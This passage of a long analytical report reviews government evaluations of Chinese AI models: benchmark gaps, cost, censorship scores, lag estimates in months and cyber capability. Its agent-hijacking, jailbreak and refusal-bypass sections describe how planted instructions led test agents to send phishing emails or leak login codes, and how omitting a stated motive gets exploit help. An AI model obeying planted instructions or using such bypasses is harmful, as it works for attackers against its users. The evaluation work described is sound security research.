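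The software result is less reliable. Developers' own scores on the software benchmark tended to be higher than CAISI's, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI's researchers attributed this to differences in tools, token budgets (how much text a model may read and write), randomness and dataset versions. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) noted that its scores on this benchmark are usually lower than other testers'. If CAISI's setup failed to bring out the models' full ability, every model's score would be lower, but not necessarily by the same amount. Such uneven effects could more easily explain a 12-point gap than a 34-point one.

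The table also shows how fast DeepSeek was improving. From R1 to V3.1, its score rose from 25% to 55% on SWE-bench Verified and from 17% to 40% on Cybench. FDD took this as a sign that American export controls on chips were not strict enough. The scores can't establish that, because nobody knows how fast DeepSeek would have improved with unlimited chips, but they do show that a September measurement of the gap would soon be out of date.

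CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November, the most capable Chinese model yet but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. CAISI slightly undersold it. Kimi matched V3.1 exactly on Cybench, but it scored 14 points higher on CVE-Bench and had the highest SMT 2025 score of any model in the table, including GPT-5.

### Was DeepSeek really more expensive?

DeepSeek's reputation rested on being cheap, so the cost finding surprised people. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across the 13 performance benchmarks. The American model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). (Put the other way round, V3.1 cost about 54% more, and not 35% more, as MeriTalk has it.)

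Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The cost of a task is therefore

cost = (tokens read × input price) + (tokens written × output price).

A model with lower prices per token can still cost more to use if it reads and writes more tokens. LLM Stats' *DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale vs GPT-5 mini Comparison* lists GPT-5-mini at $0.25 per million tokens read and $2.00 per million written. It lists the DeepSeek model, a later one than CAISI tested, at $0.28 and $0.42. On a mathematics problem with 1,000 tokens to read and 20,000 to write, GPT-5-mini would cost about 4 cents and DeepSeek about 0.9 cents, but DeepSeek would lose that advantage if it needed five times as many tokens. An agent that reads a million tokens of code and writes 20,000 would cost about 29 cents with either model, because reading accounts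 for nearly all of the cost.

CAISI compared the cost of completing benchmark tasks, so Hartford is wrong to say that it claimed a higher cost "per token". He is also wrong that it gave no method. Daily Security Review reports that CAISI explained how it had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model of similar ability, and admitted that the match was imperfect. CAISI described the procedure again in 2026. It discards American models that perform significantly worse than the Chinese one or cost significantly more per token, picks a reference model from the rest, and averages each model's cost over the tasks that both solve. That average is close to what a buyer wants to know, though it ignores money spent on failed attempts.

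An article from the news site Cryptopolitan, reposted by MEXC, raised two stronger objections. The first is that CAISI used the prices of online services, but many people choose DeepSeek so they can run it on their own machines. CAISI's figure doesn't apply to them, because their costs depend on hardware, electricity and how busy they keep the machines, and could be well above or below the list price.

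The other objection is that CAISI left out newer DeepSeek models, for which the company had cut prices by more than half. That means buyers could not rely on the finding. Work that cost $100 with V3.1 cost $65 with GPT-5-mini, or 35% less. At half of V3.1's prices, a newer DeepSeek model would do the same work for $50, or 23% less than GPT-5-mini, provided that it used about as many tokens as V3.1. CAISI could hardly have tested a model that appeared as it was finishing its work, but it should have dated its conclusion that "DeepSeek models cost more".

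CAISI's own later test, in 2026, found the opposite, with DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the nearest American match on five of seven benchmarks. By August of that year, DeepSeek was charging about 28 cents for output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). This is again a price per token, not per task, but DeepSeek's model would have to write nearly 90 times as much to cost the same.

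### How easily could attackers hijack DeepSeek agents?

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user. CAISI had earlier experimented with hijacking tests using AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank, each with tools the agent can use. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, puts a hostile instruction in the material it will read, and records whether the agent obeys that instruction.

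Agents built on R1-0528, the most resistant of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. Some of the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details in the simulation.

A ratio like this can be large just because the lower rate is tiny, so the rates themselves matter, and here they are alarming too. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review. R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). Even 4% is not safe. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker who made 25 of them would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least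 once.

The exact multiple depends on which attacks the testers use. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, so it scores better on an old test than it would on a new one. CAISI has since written that hijacking tests must keep evolving. American developers may also have prepared better for this kind of test. A fresh set of attacks could produce a multiple of five or 20, but would be unlikely to close a gap this large.

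Hartford generally advises anyone building a product to add their own protections and never rely on the model alone. This is sensible, and a careful company that did so could run DeepSeek with less risk than one would infer from CAISI's numbers. But in giving this advice, Hartford concedes that there is a weakness to protect against. Running the model locally doesn't help much either, because a hijacked agent leaks data to whoever planted the instruction, wherever the model runs. Hartford is right, though, that downloaded weights don't send data to China by themselves, and NIST's release reports no hidden backdoor.

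Open weights don't explain DeepSeek's poor resistance to hijacking either. A user who installs an email assistant has no reason to remove its protection against hijacking. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which also has open weights, withstood publicly known hijacking attacks, so DeepSeek could have done better in 2025 while still publishing its weights. The hijacking result is the soundest of the security findings.

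### Are weak refusals a security flaw?

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user writes to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found much the same in an earlier test. At the start of 2025 they tried 50 jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and o1-preview's result shows that American models were vulnerable too, but two teams using different prompts both found that DeepSeek's refusals barely worked against jailbreaks.

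Hartford says DeepSeek spent less on safety training because it had less to spend, and that CAISI would have found the same weakness to jailbreaks in other open models. He calls gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". DeepSeek seems to agree about open models in general. According to Longterm Wiki's *DeepSeek Warns of Jailbreak Risks in Open-Source AI Models*, the company published a safety evaluation in *Nature* which found that open models, including R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, are particularly vulnerable to jailbreaks.

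One possible reason is that a downloaded model comes without the outer safeguards of a closed one. Comparing the two is a fair way to judge what a customer gets, but a poor way to judge which developer trained its model better. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in 2026, CAISI took a different approach and switched off the safeguards around closed American models, so that filters would not hide what the models could do.

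The other reason is that users can alter an open model's safety mechanisms, as CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* points out, so a determined criminal may not need a jailbreak. In that case, a score of 94% overstates the difference between DeepSeek and an open model with stronger safeguards, since the criminal could remove the safeguards from either.

Refusals still stop casual misuse, and they matter to a business that offers a public chatbot and doesn't want it to write malware. Developers can also improve them while keeping the model open. Huawei and Zhejiang University produced a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong.

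The choice of American models matters much more here than it did for capability, because one excellent model can show where the frontier is but not that a country's models are generally hard to jailbreak. All four American models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk noted that CAISI had not included Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which others had found generating misinformation and hateful language. Llama and Mistral would have been useful in this test for the reason Hartford gives. NIST's headline figure of 8% combines the American reference models, so it doesn't isolate gpt-oss, the most natural comparison.

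CAISI established that DeepSeek's refusals were very weak and that those of some leading American models were much stronger. The gap could largely reflect whether a model is open or closed, or how heavily its developer spends on safety training, so the tests did not establish that it is a difference between China and the United States.

### What counts as a Communist Party narrative?

CAISI also asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese. It reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

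A narrative here is a talking point that the testers look for in an answer. In its Kimi evaluation, CAISI defined a "CCP alignment score" as the percentage of the party's talking points for a question that a model's answer aligns with, averaged over all the questions. For example, if a question has five talking points and the answer repeats one, that answer scores 20%.

Under this definition, a model that refuses to answer should score low because it repeats nothing, even though refusing to discuss a subject is the most familiar kind of censorship. CAISI uses "censored" and "aligned" almost interchangeably, but the score measures propaganda better than it measures refusals.

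The underlying rates are low, and the fourfold difference applies only to Chinese. Ticong reports that V3.1 aligned with misleading talking points 12% of the time in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In English, that is about twice as often as the American models, and an ordinary American user would rarely notice it.

The Kimi test showed the effect of language much more clearly, because CAISI added Spanish, Arabic and more questions. Kimi K2 Thinking aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as R1-0528's, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Because of the new questions, the difference between V3.1's 12% and Kimi's 26% does not show that censorship had doubled.

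Independent work supports the main result. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had already reported in June, using data from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai, that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release so far. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found official messaging in about a third of Kimi's answers to sensitive questions and a quarter of DeepSeek's. It also describes the rules behind this messaging, under which an AI service must register with the internet regulator before a public launch in China and its developer must keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

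Such rules don't explain all of the difference between languages, however. *Model Audit* compared answers to the same questions in English and Chinese from commercial models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4. Every model answered more favorably about Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese. American companies have no duty to satisfy the Chinese regulator, so the likelier cause is the Chinese text the models were trained on. CAISI's comparison with American models partly separates this effect from deliberate control.

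Hartford correctly objects that CAISI never tested American models for American bias, and a buyer in Brazil or India might want both tests. The omission doesn't invalidate the result on Chinese bias, but that result shows only whether a model repeats the Chinese government's line, not which model is more neutral overall.

It is less clear how long the political content survives once other developers change the weights. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, trained from the first, said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, concludes nearly the opposite, that developers who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove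 the official guidance. Both findings could be true, since the result probably depends on the method and on how hard the developers try. CAISI's scores apply only to the original weights, so a company that uses a modified version would have to test it again.

### How many people were using it?

According to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, to almost eleven times the earlier number. R1 came out that month, so DeepSeek started from a low base.

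CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had, after a month, 10% of the downloads that R1 had at the same age and less than 5% of those that gpt-oss had, so gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1. DeepSeek seems to have done better in actual use. Ticong reports that V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. That was about 25% more than the American open-weight baseline handled in its first month. According to Daily Security Review, modified versions of Chinese models on public sites had also, by some measures, come to outnumber modified versions of models from the major American providers combined.

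DeepSeek did grow, but CAISI was right that it trailed in adoption overall, because most people still used closed American services. Its growth had little to do with the benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* argues that being able to run and adapt a model freely can outweigh a small advantage in performance. If that is right, a government report showing that DeepSeek is somewhat behind GPT-5 will not deter many of the people who download it.

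Download counts are also a rough guide to risk. A 48% chance of sending a phishing message matters if the downloaded model runs an agent with access to a whole company's email, but not if it sits unused on a student's laptop.

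## How does a test score become "eight months behind"?

In 2025 CAISI described DeepSeek's deficit in terms of tasks solved. On 1 May 2026 it used months instead, estimating that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. A government following a plan like Aschenbrenner's needs a figure in months to judge how long it can safely pause.

Benchmarks don't measure time, so CAISI had to calculate the gap from test scores. It used each model's scores on a set of tasks to estimate its overall ability as a single number. It then plotted the abilities of the leading American models against their release dates, drew a line through them, and measured how long ago that line passed V4 Pro's level.

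### From scores to a single ability

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks that V4 Pro and two American models each solved, and how far V4 Pro trailed the stronger of the two, OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Deficit to GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 hard hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
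| Software | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| Science | FrontierScience (olympiad and doctoral-level problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
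| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |

A plain average of these percentages would treat a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, avoids this by estimating how hard each task is at the same time as how able each model is. In the version CAISI used, the probability p that a model solves a task is

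p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time.

A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit a large table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI chose the one-parameter version of this method because it is simple and predicts results well. This version assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply.

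CAISI reports the abilities as Elo scores, the scale that chess players use for ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success, and 200 points means about three times. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro is 460 points, so

odds ratio = 10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

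If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on that task would be 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. Opus 4.6 would solve it about 76% of the time.

The difference looks quite different on easier or harder tasks, as this calculation from the two scores shows.

| Task difficulty | V4 Pro's chance | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 99% | 8 |
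| 800 | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 1030 | 21% | 79% | 58 |
| 1260 | 7% | 50% | 43 |
| 1660 | 1% | 9% | 8 |

So a small difference on an easy test doesn't prove that two models are about equally able. A real benchmark also mixes easy and hard tasks, which lowers the 14-fold ratio. Suppose a third of the tasks have a difficulty of 400, a third 800 and a third 1200. V4 Pro would solve 50% of them and GPT-5.5 about 84%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task would be only five times V4 Pro's. CAISI found a similar ratio on its three most lopsided benchmarks.

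Finally, CAISI chose to weight the five domains equally, and to weight the benchmarks within each domain equally.

### From points to months

To add dates, CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from 16 benchmarks, plotted them by release date and fitted a straight line to each country's frontier models by least squares, the usual way of drawing a line through scattered points. The lag is the horizontal distance between V4 Pro and the American line:

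lag in months = (American trend today − V4 Pro's ability) / monthly rise of the American trend.

CAISI shows the trend as a line on a chart but doesn't give its slope. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.5 lies exactly on the American line. If the line rises by 57.5 points a month, a gap of 460 points is eight months. At 40 points a month, the same gap is eleven and a half months, and at 80 it is less than six. So for a given gap in ability, the faster American models have been improving, the *shorter* the Chinese lag is in months.

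GPT-5.5 probably doesn't lie exactly on the trend line. tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025 and V4 Pro at about 800, a rise of about 43 points a month, and finds a similar slope for American models. At that rate, 460 points would take nearly 11 months. One possible explanation for the difference from CAISI's eight months is that GPT-5.5 was unusually good for its date, about 115 points above the line. These figures are rough readings from CAISI's chart, but they show that comparing a model with the trend and comparing it with the best single model can give answers months apart.

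A simpler check needs no slope. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The two methods agree, so the result probably doesn't come from using a straight line.

Chance is also a small problem. CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way for both GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two models is uncertain by about 40 points either way, or less than a month at 57.5 points a month. The margin doesn't cover the much more important possibility that different benchmarks would have given a different answer.

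### Which tests produce the gap?

V4 Pro was within seven points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks and more than 30 points behind on the other three, PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2.

On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own published results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI's results support this on the six benchmarks where the gaps were small. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of them, and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-bench Verified. On the other three benchmarks, it trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points. Those three account for most of the difference between a two-month gap and an eight-month one.

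Those three tests have half the total weight, while the three mathematics tests share a fifth. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber benchmark of the nine and ARC-AGI-2 the only one for abstract reasoning, so each gets its domain's full weight of a fifth. PortBench gets half of the software domain's fifth. (The shares in the full fit may differ somewhat, since it drew on 16 benchmarks.) By a crude calculation with percentages, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by an average of 20 points with CAISI's weights, 14 points if all nine benchmarks count equally, and four points without the three.

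The other six tests aren't necessarily more accurate than the three. In mathematics, both models score near the ceiling, where even a large difference in ability would hardly show. But that doesn't explain the small gaps on FrontierScience and SWE-bench Verified. V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks on each, and a model 460 points stronger should have solved well over 90%, yet GPT-5.5 solved only 79% and 81%. Faulty tasks that no model can pass might explain part of the shortfall, but the more natural explanation is that V4 Pro's ability varies by field. It was close to the frontier in science and in repairing familiar kinds of software, and far behind in hacking, abstract puzzles and porting code. "Eight months" is an average across these fields and may not be right for any one of them.

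The evidence behind the three large gaps is also uneven. PortBench is CAISI's own and is not public. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its ARC-AGI-2 set "semi-private", which means a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. CAISI lists both as held-out, but not CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it built from challenges on a platform developed at Arizona State University.

V4 Pro's 32% on that benchmark is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran the model on a subset of the challenges and used IRT to fill in the rest. This is a reasonable way to save time if the subset is representative, but the weakest of the nine measurements still has a fifth of the weight.

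### Was the choice of tests fair?

Critics of CAISI's 2025 evaluation complained that outsiders can't check a private test. The complaint has more force here because V4 Pro did much worse on the private tests. CAISI's defense is that developers have not trained models on these tests.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds open ones 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, also thinks open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. So CAISI's private sets are not unusual in making Chinese models look weaker. The larger gap on private tests doesn't prove contamination, because those tests are often newer and harder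 too, and closed models might be better at new, hard tasks.

The way CAISI ran the tests may also have slightly favored the American models. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented processors, so DeepSeek never saw the questions. But GPT-5.5 is closed, so questions put to it would normally pass through OpenAI's computers, which may have given OpenAI access to them. There is no sign that any developer trained on the questions.

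The complaint about the choice of benchmarks is harder to answer. CAISI says that it committed to its suite in advance and didn't pick benchmarks for their results. That rules out the worst kind of bias and is better than letting a developer choose which scores to advertise. Publishing a dated list of the benchmarks would be better still. But a suite fixed in advance can still reflect its makers' interests. A national security agency has good reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight, while a company choosing a model to summarize contracts does not. CAISI's chart of the disagreement also made the contrast look starker than it was, because it set DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks beside only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged.

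In the agent tests, CAISI also gave every model the same simple agent program and the same token limits. After weighting different kinds of token, the limits were a million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half a million for SWE-bench Verified. This makes the scores comparable, but one program may suit some models better than others, and nobody can tell from the published scores whether it does. To check its installation of V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. That is good evidence that the model was working properly, but because GPQA-Diamond is a set of science questions, it doesn't show that CAISI had elicited the model's best work as an agent.

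Critics can also object that CAISI's cost comparison used only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, which is too few to represent American prices in general. CAISI says no other model passed its filter for similar performance and price. The result also depended heavily on the task, with V4 Pro ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive on individual benchmarks. However, the comparison mostly favored DeepSeek, so it is hard to see as rigged, and the eight-month estimate doesn't depend on it.

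### Why do other estimates disagree?

The same model can be measured as two months behind or eight. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, found that V4 Pro was level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap recorded on that index.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows the disagreement more fully. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates its lag in several ways. On the Artificial Analysis index, it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the nearest American models, or 2.9 months behind by trend lines. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the nearest models, or 6.1 months behind by trend lines. Together, the choice of index and method changes the estimated lag fivefold.

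Artificial Analysis sets its index weights by hand, and at the time agents and short coding tasks made up 58% of the index. scaling01 accepts that the index tracks everyday usefulness but says it doesn't track general ability, partly because it doesn't account for how hard each benchmark is. The objection to hand-picked weights also applies to CAISI, although CAISI does estimate difficulty.

The ECI is closer to CAISI's method. The paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), describes a model similar to IRT, which puts models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a third parameter, the slope, describes how sharply a benchmark's scores respond to capability:

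score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

CAISI uses no such slope, but it works from individual tasks, while Epoch works from whole benchmarks. Epoch can therefore use results published by others and cover far more models, but this means it relies mostly on public tests.

Epoch's headline figure also depends on its rule for when one model has caught up with another. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. An open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. The average lag was four months under this generous rule, and six months if the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher. The average gap in capability was eight points under both rules. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by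 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months.

These comparisons are between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. The two kinds of comparison usually give similar results because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but a closed Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max doesn't count toward the open side. Epoch AI compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, so the average is less useful as a measure of the current gap than of the whole period.

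Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a more recent ECI gap of five points on 1 September 2026, which is a little over four months at 14 points a year. Mozilla also estimated the lag using data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take humans. Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. Mozilla put the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so the lag is 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or 4.4 months. This conversion also depends on how fast the leader improves. With the four-month doubling time that scaling01 uses, the same ratio would mean a lag of 3.2 months.

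A small percentage gap between scores can correspond to a lag of months. By scaling01's estimates, Kimi K3 scored 155.5 on the ECI and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 160, a difference of 2.8%, and Kimi K3 was still about five months behind the frontier. A percentage also depends on where a scale has its zero, which is often arbitrary. Stanford's AI Index 2026 therefore need not contradict the estimates in months. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Stanford described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The same weakness affects China Daily's other figure, from Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, down from 9% in May.

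A few weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index, with 60% of the weight on private test sets or held-out answers. The gap between the best open model and the leader grew from three points to 12, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. The best models whose weights were already public, including a version of V4.1 Flash, scored 32. This is the clearest support for CAISI's use of private tests, but Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects tested, so secrecy may not explain the whole increase. It dropped three benchmarks and added a set of scientific research tasks on which most open models scored under 10%. Kimi K3.1 Pro did have the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the coding tests, so open models did not fall behind on everything.

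Artificial Analysis changes its main index too often for comparisons over time, so it also launched a Progress Index with one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used it for the newest estimate. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. Neither model changed in between, but a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. It therefore means little without a date, and an estimate made just after a Chinese release will make China's lag look short.

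The table gives the newest general estimate from each source.

| Source | Date of estimate | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to about the end of 2025 | China with the United States | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open with closed models | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter rule |
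| ECI, as read by Mozilla | 1 September 2026 | Open with closed models | 5 points |
| Stanford, via China Daily | March 2026 | Best American with best Chinese model | 2.7% |
| Artificial Analysis | 27 October 2026 | Open with closed models | 12 points, or 26 for weights already public |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models | 93 days |

The table's rows use different tests and different rules, so they can't show that the lead shrank from eight months to three during 2026. V4 Pro itself was only 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in the spring. A trend is only visible within one measure. All the estimates in months also depend on released models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag in a particular field can also differ from the general figure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on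 cyber* finds a longer lag for cyber.

Each lag in the table measures how long ago the leader was at the rival's present level. A government considering a pause needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. By scaling01's trend lines, Kimi K3 was six months behind, but Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, until March 2027, 11 months after its release. That forecast ranges from under nine months to over 14, and it assumes that Chinese progress continues at its past rate, which an American pause might change.

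## What do tests of newer Chinese models show about cyberattack capability?

In CAISI's May 2026 tests, hacking was one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest areas. By September, Anthropic was reporting that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, whereas Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected users for fear of misuse.

Most of the tests in between used one of two kinds of task. In an exploit task, the model gets a program with a known flaw and has to write code (an exploit) that takes advantage of it. In a cyber range, the model has to move through a simulated computer network as an intruder would.

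### How good was GLM-5.2 at hacking?

Z.ai, a Beijing company founded by Tsinghua University researchers in 2019, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), finished on 8 July, describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI judged that its overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its cyber ability matched that of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The table gives the cyber scores in percent.

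| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (exploit milestones reached) | 21 | 38 | 41 | 57 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges solved) | 39 | 48 | 71 | 66 |

The match with Opus 4.6 is approximate. CAISI had earlier given that model 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, seven points more than GLM-5.2.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and builds the most powerful exploit it can. Each flaw has 16 possible milestones, ranging from little more than reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. Attackers can often study published patches too, so the test resembles real attempts to exploit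 a flaw before users install the patch.

CAISI ran the American models without their outer safeguards, so the scores understate how useful GLM-5.2 is to a criminal compared with those models. Someone who can't get past OpenAI's filters will get less help from GPT-5.5 than its score suggests.

An attacker can easily avoid GLM-5.2's trained-in refusals by leaving out the motive. The model refused most of 30 requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without mentioning a bad motive. A developer can't easily fix this by having the model refuse all exploit work, because security staff write exploits to test their own systems.

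GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI scored whether and how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how much they would help someone do harm.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better on agent hijacking, where DeepSeek had done badly in 2025. CAISI hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and situation, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks on a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than closed American ones. This second test is more limited evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one way of planting it.

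### How long do defenders have to prepare?

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, gives a practical reason for measuring the lag. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from an open-weight model, which will lack the same safeguards and can't be withdrawn. UK AISI calls this interval preparation time. The White House made a similar argument when it described American models as a preview of what adversaries will have, but UK AISI's applies to open and closed models from any country.

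UK AISI first ran GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task. The tasks range in difficulty from 18 that a data analyst might manage to eight that need an expert with at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did not get as far as Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released.

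Both Chinese models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. UK AISI can't tell whether the next step was too hard for the model or whether the model lost track of a long plan. It treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

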